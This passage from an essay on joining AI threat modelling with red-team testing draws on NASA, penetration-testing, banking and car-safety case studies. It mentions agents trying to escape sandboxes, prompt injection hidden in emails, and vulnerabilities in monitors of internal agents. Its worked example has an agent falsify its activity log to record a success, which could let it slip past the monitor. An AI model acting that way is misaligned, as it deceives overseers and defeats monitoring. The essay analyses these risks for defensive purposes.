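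Putting analysts and testers on one team should reduce structural secrecy, because the threat modeller would hear about the 40 attempts in everyday conversation. It is less likely to prevent normalization of deviance. The shuttle's engineers already did both jobs, predicting how the seals would behave and examining them after each flight, yet the problem still came to seem acceptable. A reviewer without that history might have been more alarmed. But the engineers who gave the warning before the launch also knew the seals well, so familiarity did not keep everyone from seeing the danger.

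Knowing about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. Vaughan published the study in 1996. In 2003, foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan took part in the investigation, and its findings were similar to those on Challenger.

### Who decides what to test

Vaughan had to reconstruct NASA's decisions from documents, but other researchers have interviewed testers about their current work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. They worked at technology companies, universities, and firms that test other companies' systems.

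At a social media company, one tester's team received a list of keywords that the company's chatbot should not use and divided it among four people. They discussed only the words on the list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a similar list of 4,000 to 5,000 terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. Such lists give testers the terms from a threat model without the reasoning behind them. Testers can check whether the chatbot uses a word, but they cannot tell which harm the word stands for or recognize the same harm in an answer that avoids all the listed words.

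The same expert's manager told testers to leave out published attacks because the engineers "would have fixed it already". Testers could have checked this assumption about another team's work in minutes by trying the attacks.

Other testers had more freedom. One described a day of researching new threats, then planning and running simulated attacks, and finally reporting to other departments. Because this person did both the threat modelling and the testing, no information could be lost in a handoff between the two. The tester still had to persuade the departments that received the report.

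Customers also restrict tests. For *You've Got Your Nice List of Bugs, Now What?* (2020), Alomar, Wijesekera and colleagues interviewed 53 managers, penetration testers, bug bounty hunters and other security practitioners in ten countries. One said that clients ask for a red team but then want to "put a bunch of rules around it". Clients can have good reasons, such as protecting financial data. Another interviewee suggested a worse reason, which is that clients may worry a red team will find something illegal and have to report it.

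At New York City's Cyber Command, employees' own threat models led to new tests. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, taught threat modelling to 25 employees, 37% of the workforce, and followed the results for 120 days. Each employee spent an hour in class and an hour applying the method to their own job. They first identified the asset their work depended on most, then what it needed to function, how each of those things could fail, and who or what could cause the failure. Finally, they wrote a plan of defence.

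One employee concluded that automatic scanners would miss complicated flaws and recommended paying outside hackers to look for them. The agency tried this for 24 hours on one web service with 17 hackers, who found three flaws that nobody at the agency had known about. Staff repaired them. Other employees pointed out parts of the network that the agency could not monitor. It installed 1,331 new sensors there, which helped it identify 541 attempted intrusions, 59 of them critical.

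These are good results for two hours of training per person, but the study had no comparison group. Many of the recommendations were basic, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, and a consultant with a checklist might have made them too. One of the researchers worked for the agency, and two of its leaders judged the quality of the plans. The case does show that a threat model can lead quickly to a useful test when the analyst's managers are willing to act on it. Within a week, six participants turned a wall of their meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which the agency's leaders later made official.

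### What happens to a finding

Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, followed findings from testers back to the people who could learn from them. They spent a year studying a team of 37 that developed a business dashboard at a large software company. Outside consultants attacked the product for two months and entered 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical, in the team's issue tracker. A month later, they ran a three-day workshop for 23 of the team's members.

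Before the workshop, the team had fixed only about two of the vulnerabilities (4%). Of the 12 people who answered a questionnaire at that point, eight had not looked at the results. In the two months after the workshop, the team fixed about 43 (77%). This could mean that developers act on findings once they have met the person who made them, but Türpe and colleagues point out that the product's release cycle may also explain the timing.

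The team eventually fixed almost everything in the tickets it was handed, but when Türpe and colleagues interviewed 14 of its members six to ten months after the workshop, they found hardly any change in how the team worked. When asked who was responsible for security, one interviewee answered, "All of us [are responsible], or not?" Managers had wanted to get the "number down", and developers got no extra time or credit for preventing similar flaws.

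The consultants had classified the 56 vulnerabilities into 22 types. A penetration test finds only some of a product's flaws, so there were probably more of each type. A threat modeller could have asked where the others might be and which wrong assumption had let them in, but nobody had that job. An AI company could make the same mistake if it blocked 50 dangerous prompts one by one without updating its threat model.

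A former Microsoft employee recalls on the Shostack + Friends Blog that after the security tests of Windows Vista, the company drew up "bug bars" to clarify which flaws staff had to fix before release. According to the blog, the aim of security work is to get flaws fixed, "not just found and filed". A bug bar helps with individual flaws, but it would not require anyone to revise a threat model.

Sometimes staff understand a finding and decide not to fix it. For *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model*, Palombo, Tabari and colleagues (2020) placed two doctoral students in a software company for a combined year and a half. The students wrote code, went to meetings, attacked the company's products and watched how colleagues reacted to what they found. The researchers concluded that staff sometimes introduced or overlooked vulnerabilities on purpose because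 they had to satisfy several parties with different responsibilities, not because they lacked skill.

*Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company* (2019), an earlier summary of the fieldwork, lists some of the reasons staff gave for not fixing flaws. One was that fixing every problem would cost too much, which may well be true. Another was that attackers were unlikely to discover flaws that had been in the software for years. The second reason is very close to NASA's reasoning about the O-rings, because in both cases people took the lack of an accident so far as evidence of safety.

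Palombo and colleagues recommend that security experts work side by side with developers. In a later study, *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021), a doctoral student joined a software company as an engineer for eight months, and the development team's security practices improved during that time. The researchers attribute the improvement to engineers seeing how security knowledge applied to their own product, with help from colleagues who already had it. The consultants' workshop had taught people to attack software but not how to change their daily work. The two outcomes suggest that lasting contact works better than a single handover, although each study covers one team and the student may have contributed to the improvement.

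### Thirty practitioners at six companies

AI companies had similar problems before they had large teams for testing dangerous capabilities. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 about how they managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as harm to disadvantaged groups. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The paper calls risk management practices at the time "disjointed".

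The practitioners used two main kinds of assessment, which correspond roughly to hazard analysis and testing. They mapped possible harms by reading about related technologies and imagining the best and worst outcomes, and engineers measured the model's properties. The engineers routinely tested properties such as accuracy, but any test of a social risk was "bespoke for every project", so whether a harm they had identified had a matching test depended on the project. One researcher said that one of the biggest open problems was turning complicated social ideas into something a company can measure at scale.

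Practitioners also disagreed about basic terms. A product manager said sociologists think about harm while engineers think about failure. The same manager did not know whether the research team that made the adversarial test data or the product managers who used it should check that it was representative. An ethics analyst said the team assessing a component may have no power to act on what it finds. Even at companies with a formal ethics review, product teams could sometimes choose whether to take part.

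Rismani and colleagues then introduced STPA and FMEA, two methods they later applied to image generators. They spent about five minutes explaining each method and about ten discussing it. The practitioners liked the structure of both. They thought STPA was better at showing how a model interacts with people and other systems, and several wanted to use the methods earlier in development.

They also raised practical objections. A product manager said that the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new kind of employee. A programme manager expected STPA to need more coordination between teams, although it could also help to fix poor coordination. STPA starts from a model of the whole system, and a researcher had found it very hard to get people to write one down for machine learning systems. Others wondered how either method would work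 for a large language model, which has no single use. FMEA's likelihood scores could also be hard to supply. Before the two methods were discussed, one researcher said of risk assessment in general that people may not know whether a risk is 10% or 90% likely.

These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering. They had no time to comment properly on STPA's loss scenarios, the step that explains why a control fails. The researchers recruited people they knew of and others those people recommended, and several of the researchers worked at Google. The interviews ended three months before ChatGPT's release, and none of the questions concerned catastrophic risks. The interviews are better evidence of how unclear responsibility causes problems than of how AI companies now divide the work.

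### Does distance help testers speak freely?

Some of the interviews support keeping testers apart from the people whose work they check. Rismani and colleagues report that the people who pointed out social and ethical risks often sat outside the product teams and were not rewarded for launching on time. But they then had to persuade the engineers who could change the model. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that companies' own safety teams can be pressured to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model too early.

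In the Chinese interviews, two university researchers said that testers in their position report findings directly to regulators, which company testers largely avoid doing. Another university researcher thought that testers who know how developers trained a model will look for flaws in the training, walk into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative. This is a clear argument for independent testing, but it did not come from a company tester describing personal experience.

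Testers who worked for outside firms also faced pressure. Two of the strongest complaints that Ren and colleagues heard came from testers at outsourcing firms. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. The other had tested weather prediction software and paused the sensors connected to it. When the testers produced fake disaster warnings, leaders at first saw a chance for publicity. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design.

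Alomar and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary security work, where clients had asked outside testers to lower severity ratings and remove vulnerabilities from their reports. One tester's client wanted to "make the check box go away" rather than solve the underlying problem.

Late testing makes such pressure worse. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red-teaming starts after developers have built the software, and four said it sometimes starts just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and causes delays. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, which would make it easier to act on testers' findings, regardless of who employs the testers.

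The testers complained about developers, product managers and clients, who had deadlines to meet or a design to defend. None of them talked about distance from threat modellers. A tester who shared an office with a threat modeller could be just as free to speak, if neither reported to the person in charge of the launch.

### What the newest interviews add

People who create public tests often do not know how their tests are used. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks covering subjects such as mental health and bias, between November 2025 and January 2026. One had published a benchmark and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether any AI developer had adopted it. Those who worked in industry said that for their own safety evaluations they relied on red-teaming, records of product use and user feedback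 rather than published benchmarks.

Information therefore does not pass in either direction. Companies learn from their users which dangers are real, but the people who write public benchmarks don't see the companies' records. The benchmark writers may have thought hard about a danger, but they cannot tell whether any company tests for it.

One benchmark developer also pointed out that a bad score usually has no clear consequence. Gekker and colleagues recommend that experts agree on a threshold before a test, which would solve this problem when the test informs a known decision. But the developer of a public benchmark does not know who will use it or for what decision, so cannot set such a threshold.

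In the interviews, a developer of a mental health benchmark reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful, and needed group training and several rounds of rating. Any team would face such disagreement, which some of the five saw as an obstacle to overcome and others saw as information about how people differ. If a third of the experts think an answer is dangerous but testers report only the majority's rating, a hazard analyst will not learn about the minority's concern.

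### How handovers fail, but not how often

Researchers rely on interviews partly because companies seldom let them watch teams at work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) gives this reason for using interviews, and many of its 22 interviewees were students. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) build products on existing models rather than develop the models. Staff who write threat models or test the most capable models are hard to reach, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can say.

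The handovers in these studies also differ from those between AI threat modellers and testers. At the software company, consultants reported to developers. In New York, employees took their threat models to their own managers. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed had to convince product teams, and the Chinese testers had to convince developers and bosses. Similar failures seem likely between threat modellers and testers, since they too have different vocabularies, schedules and managers. But they may get on better than the groups in these studies, because a tester's finding does not usually create months of extra work for a threat modeller.

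Interviews are a good way to learn why a handover failed. Someone counting tickets would not have learned that a manager had hinted that the defenders should win. But people remember dramatic episodes better than the many times a colleague read a report and fixed the problem, and someone with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

The number of people who describe a failure is also weak evidence of how often it happens. Suppose each of 17 testers tells an interviewer about one finding that managers ignored. Managers ignored 1% of findings if each tester has made 100, and half if each has made two, but the transcripts could be the same in both cases. In the earlier calculation, separate teams did better than a joined team as long as fewer than 30% of handovers failed. Interviews like these can't show whether the actual rate is above or below 30%.

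## Ways of joining the work, and what each costs

A company can connect hazard analysis and testing without putting everyone on one team. It can give two separate teams a shared record, move an analyst in with the testers, hold joint exercises, create a combined team for each kind of risk, or have an outsider check a combined team. Organizations already use something like each of these, mostly in banking and computer security. The evidence for them is thin, because it comes mainly from practitioners' experience and single cases.

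### A register between separate teams

A traceability register links each hazard to its tests and each test finding to a hazard. Analysts and testers keep their own managers and methods, and each team fills in its own part. An empty cell shows a hazard that the testers have not yet covered or a finding that the analysts have not yet linked to a hazard.

Large European banks separate similar roles when they test their defences. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets rules for tests in which attackers try to break into a bank's live systems without its security staff knowing. Threat intelligence specialists study likely attackers and write the attack scenarios, much as threat modellers do. If the specialists and testers work for the same firm, the specialists must be separate from the testers and may not report to them. This is a closer precedent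 for separating threat modellers from testers than IV&V, in which the same checkers may do both jobs.

The rules also require regular contact. The specialists present their scenarios, the testers judge which ones are feasible, and the bank selects at least three. The specialists then stay available for questions during the attack, which lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards the bank must write a plan that lists each finding's root cause, who is responsible for fixing it, and when the fix should be complete. An AI company could record the same details in its register. But the bank's plan does not have to include a revised threat scenario, so a bank could fix every finding and leave its analysis unchanged.

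A register's main weakness is that it contains only what people write down. The tester in the earlier example left 40 escape attempts out of a report because the sandbox had held, and would probably leave them out of the register too.

### Analysts and testers side by side

A threat modeller who sits with the testers would probably hear about those 40 attempts. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, recommends this kind of close cooperation, though not a merged team. *Getting a Pentest?* (CMS, 2023) points out that penetration testers usually have one or two weeks, about once a year, and spend much of that time getting past the outer defences. Threat modellers can direct them to the most important parts of the system, then use the results to correct the threat model.

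CMS gives no figures to show that this works. In *Improving Penetration Testing Methodologies for Security-Based Risk Assessment*, Dawson and McDonald (2016) report that threat modelling gave them better descriptions of possible attacks to guide their tests, but they tried it only on Wireshark, a network tool.

A threat modeller who briefs the testers every morning risks narrowing what they look for, because the briefings are a form of instruction. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran simulated attacks in which they changed only the instructions. The instructions had a significant effect on how often the attacks succeeded, and Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit the harms an exercise can find. The simulated attackers were AI models, so people may react differently.

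Purple teaming joins a different pair, the attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team), who share findings during the exercise. In one version, called catch-and-release, the defenders tell the attackers what they have detected. If the attackers confirm that the activity was theirs, the defenders let them continue so that both sides can learn about the later stages of the attack. The Dutch central bank, DNB (2026), requires a purple teaming phase in every test under its ART scheme. The EU regulation requires banks to hold a purple teaming exercise within 10 weeks of the end of the covert attack.

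The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) warns against using purple teaming as a substitute for the covert attack. It describes purple teaming during the attack as a last resort, for instance when the defenders have discovered the test and it could not otherwise continue. Defenders may also find it hard to start cooperating with people who were attacking them the day before. The ECB bases its advice on experience from numerous tests, not on a comparison of tests with and without purple teaming.

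At an AI company, testers could try to get an agent out of its sandbox while the monitoring staff watch and respond. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists red team versus blue team exercises among the ways to test AI safeguards. But attackers and defenders can work well together without telling the threat modeller anything. The ECB avoids this by having the threat intelligence specialists advise on the scenarios, and an AI company would have to include its threat modellers in the exercise too.

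### One team for both jobs

If one team handles each risk area, the people who write the cyber threat models also run the cyber tests, so they don't have to pass a surprising result to another team. OpenAI's division of the work by subject may be an example, although the company has not said whether each leader controls both jobs. The trial of CORAL offers some support, since the people who did both jobs listed five risks that earlier testers had not. Ren and colleagues found a related combination at the companies they studied in China, where the same people or units often handled both attack and defence.

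The main weakness, as with OpenAI's subject teams, is in handling hazards that involve more than one area. A company could make one analyst responsible for them, but that analyst would depend on handovers from every team.

The last arrangement adds an independent reviewer to a joined team. In March 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to systems, staff and documents much as employees do. The result shows that an outsider can find what a company has missed, though an employee with three free weeks might have found the same vulnerabilities.

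The reviewer also sees only what the company allows. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure.

The table below compares the arrangements on the two ways teams can lose a hazard, both taken from the earlier handover calculation. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

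| Arrangement | Handover failures | Shared blind spots | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register between separate teams | Fewer, if both teams keep it current | Little change | Time spent on records |
| Threat modeller among the testers | Many fewer | More, if testers adopt the modeller's picture | Testers' fresh view |
| Purple teaming | Fewer, for the attacks in the exercise | Slightly fewer, if defenders question the scenarios | Staff time and the element of surprise |
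| One team for each risk area | Very few within an area, more between areas | More | Gaps between areas |
| Joined team with an outside reviewer | Very few within the team, some with the reviewer | Fewer than in a joined team alone | Fees, staff time and security precautions |

A register is the cheapest arrangement to start with, and a company that chooses another will probably need one as well. For example, two people who share an office can remember why they ran a test, but one of them may leave before the model changes.

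### How carmakers look for unknown hazards

In the car industry, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), requires analysis and testing to alternate. It covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, for instance because the software misinterprets sensor data. It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

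| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car brakes for a stopped lorry | The car sometimes brakes for a metal bridge, and engineers know it |
| **Unknown** | An unusual road layout that nobody has considered and the car handles well | A mix of low sun and wet road that nobody has considered and that makes the car brake |

The examples in the table are invented. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps that run from analysis to testing. Analysts start from the car's design and identify hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason. They decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, then look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that would trigger them. If the risk is too high, engineers change the design to make unsafe scenarios safe, and the analysts start again. Once the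 design looks good enough, testers check the known unsafe scenarios, then search for unknown ones, for example by driving on real roads.

The work continues after the car goes on sale. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the manufacturer must set up a process for monitoring cars in use before releasing them. The manufacturer may have to reconsider its risk evaluation if a new hazard appears or an assumption changes, for example because a traffic rule has changed.

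The standard's example of automatic emergency braking shows how much testing this can take. Braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, so it must not happen more often than human drivers cause such collisions. Suppose human drivers cause one every million kilometres (an invented figure). If unnecessary braking happens at random and at the same rate, the chance of seeing none in *d* million kilometres is e^(−*d*). This falls to 5% at *d* = 3.0, so testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this have to drive 3 million kilometres without a case. If one case occurs, they need about 4.7 million kilometres in total.

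For more highly automated cars, Betschinske and colleagues find that such distances become impractical, and that none of the alternatives they examined can fully replace road testing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that if there are very many kinds of unknown hazards, each of them rare, a manufacturer may also be unable to afford to find enough of them.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

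Car engineers can specify in advance the types of road, speeds and weather a car is designed for, which they call its operational design domain. A general-purpose model has no such limits, because one customer may use it to plan a holiday and the next to write malicious code. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the huge number of applications makes the risks of such models intractable to evaluate, and proposes defining an operational design domain for AI systems too. A company could do this for one product, such as an agent that books travel for a single firm's employees, but not for everything that customers might build on the same model.

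*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, is based on the assumption that engineers can write complete enough specifications before release. AI developers are further from this than car engineers are. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and published lists of AI risks can seem more complete than they are.

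The statistics also carry over poorly to AI. Three million uneventful kilometres are good evidence about next year's driving if traffic stays similar, but a million harmless conversations are much weaker evidence about an attacker, who will search for the one prompt that works and may then share it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. Its 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Many AI threat models are mainly about this kind of deliberate abuse.

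An AI company can still borrow the loop by reopening its analysis when a finding or a product change contradicts an assumption. The standard also treats searching for unknown scenarios and checking known ones as separate tasks. A company that copied this would reserve some of its testers' time for open-ended exploration, even when known threats could fill the whole schedule. It could also release a model to a few customers first and study how they use it, although later customers may use it differently.

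### A worked register

Suppose a company plans to release an office agent on 1 July, after a release review on 24 June. The agent reads email, edits files and pays invoices. On 28 May, the product team gives it memory that lasts between sessions. On 8 June, a threat modeller and the head of testing go through the register together.

| Hazard | Test | Last run |
|---|---|---|
| H1: The agent obeys instructions hidden in an email and sends out confidential files | 500 emails with hidden instructions, each tested separately | 20 May |
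| H2: The agent writes malicious code for an untrained user | 40 requests for malicious code | 2 June |
| H3: The agent deletes files that the user wants to keep | 200 filing tasks | 3 June |
| H4: The agent pays a forged invoice | None | Never |
| H5: The monitoring system misses a harmful action | 50 harmful actions planted by testers | 4 June |

| Finding | Linked hazard |
|---|---|
| F1: The agent obeyed 3 of the 500 hidden instructions | H1 |
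| F2: The agent wrote no working malicious code in 40 requests | H2 |
| F3: The agent deleted the wrong file in 2 of 200 tasks | H3 |
| F4: After failing at a task, the agent changed its activity log to record a success | None |
| F5: The monitoring system caught 48 of the 50 planted actions | H5 |

H4 is an untested threat, and F4 is an unmodelled finding. The test for H1 is out of date because testers ran it before the agent had a memory.

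| Gap | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| H4 has no test | Head of testing | Have testers send the agent forged invoices | 17 June |
| F4 has no hazard | Threat modeller | Add a hazard, or record why the finding does not matter | 10 June |
| The test for H1 is out of date | Threat modeller | Describe how an attacker could use the memory | 10 June |
| The test for H1 is out of date | Head of testing | Have testers run a new test that covers several sessions | 19 June |

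Repeating the old test for H1 would not be enough, because it checks each email separately. With a memory, the agent could store an instruction from Monday's email and obey it on Friday, so the threat modeller has to act before the testers do. The product manager should have marked the test as out of date on 28 May, which would have given everyone 11 more days.

F4 has an early deadline because it may affect F5. If the monitoring system relies on the activity log, an agent could hide a harmful action by falsifying the log, and the monitoring test's score of 48 out of 50 is too optimistic. A simple program could find the empty cells and compare the dates, but somebody who knows how the monitoring works has to notice the connection between F4 and F5. The testers should then repeat the monitoring test with false log entries, also by 19 June.

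If the invoice test is not ready by the review, the manager in charge of the release can switch off payments, postpone the release, or sign a statement accepting the risk. Without such a rule, nothing enforces the deadlines in the register.

### Objections

A register with no gaps can still omit the worst hazard, because both teams may have overlooked it. To reduce shared blind spots, analysts and testers can write separate lists before comparing them, and some testers can work without seeing the threat model. The rules for European banks allow one of the chosen scenarios to be a speculative attack not based on current intelligence. Given the results of Feffer and colleagues, it would also make sense to vary the instructions between testers. These measures don't help much with hazards that everyone finds hard to imagine.

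Joining the teams can also make testers less independent, since people who helped write a threat model may want the results to support it. Separate managers and a right to take concerns above a manager would partly address this. Charnock and colleagues want outside assessors to keep editorial control of their reports, and want serious or unresolved concerns to reach the company's board. Internal testers could have a similar right to approach the board. Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to be continuous, but an assessor who spends years in a company's offices could gradually adopt its assumptions.

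Keeping the register current takes a lot of staff time when models change every month. Suppose it has 60 hazards, and checking one hazard with its tests and findings takes two hours. A full monthly check then takes 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. The company can avoid most of this work if each row lists what the test depends on, such as the agent's tools, its memory or the monitoring system. A change that affects 10 rows then takes 20 hours to check. But a newly trained model could affect every row, and rerunning the tests would take far longer than updating the record. The company could rerun the automated tests immediately and do the rest in order of severity, but if new models arrive faster than staff can test them, it will have to slow or limit its releases. Even with a current register, staff still have to work out what a result means for the overall risk, and Ziosi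 and colleagues find little guidance on that.

Outside reviewers often get too little time and access to catch what a joined team misses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, outside reviewers could design their own tests, correct mistakes and repeat surprising results. The paper's longest category of access time is more than 20 working days, but Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Outsiders can also often send prompts and read the answers but not examine the model's internal workings.

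In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to test a model. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

European banks have to allow at least 12 weeks for the attack alone, but they are testing systems already in use, so a long test does not delay a launch. AI companies could avoid some of the delay by letting outsiders examine threat models, sandboxes and monitoring while a model is still in training. Embedded assessments make this possible, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting them. Companies worry that outsiders will leak secrets, but they can reduce this risk by vetting the assessors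 and limiting what they take off the premises.

A chief executive's promise still depends on goodwill. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. An annual audit might reveal that a company keeps no register, but it would come too late to catch a test that went out of date a month before a release.
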